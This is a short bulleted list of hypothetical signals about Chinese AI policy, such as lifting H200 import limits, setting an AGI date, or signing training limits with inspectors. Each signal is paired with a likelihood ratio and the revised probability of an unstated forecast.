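- **Beijing lifts its limits on H200 imports and sends most of the chips to one site.** A ratio of 5 would raise it to about 25%.
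- **The premier sets a date for AGI in the annual work report, next due in March 2027.** A ratio of 4 would raise it to about 21%, provided that the surrounding text made clear he meant human-level AI.
- **Regulators tell the leading laboratories to stop releasing their best models openly.** A ratio of 2 would raise it to about 12%. The effect is smaller because fear of misuse could explain the order too.
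- **The cluster studies lead to several regional centres serving ordinary customers.** A ratio of 0.5 would lower it to about 3%.
- **China signs written limits on training large models and admits inspectors.** A ratio of 0.3 would lower it to about 2%.
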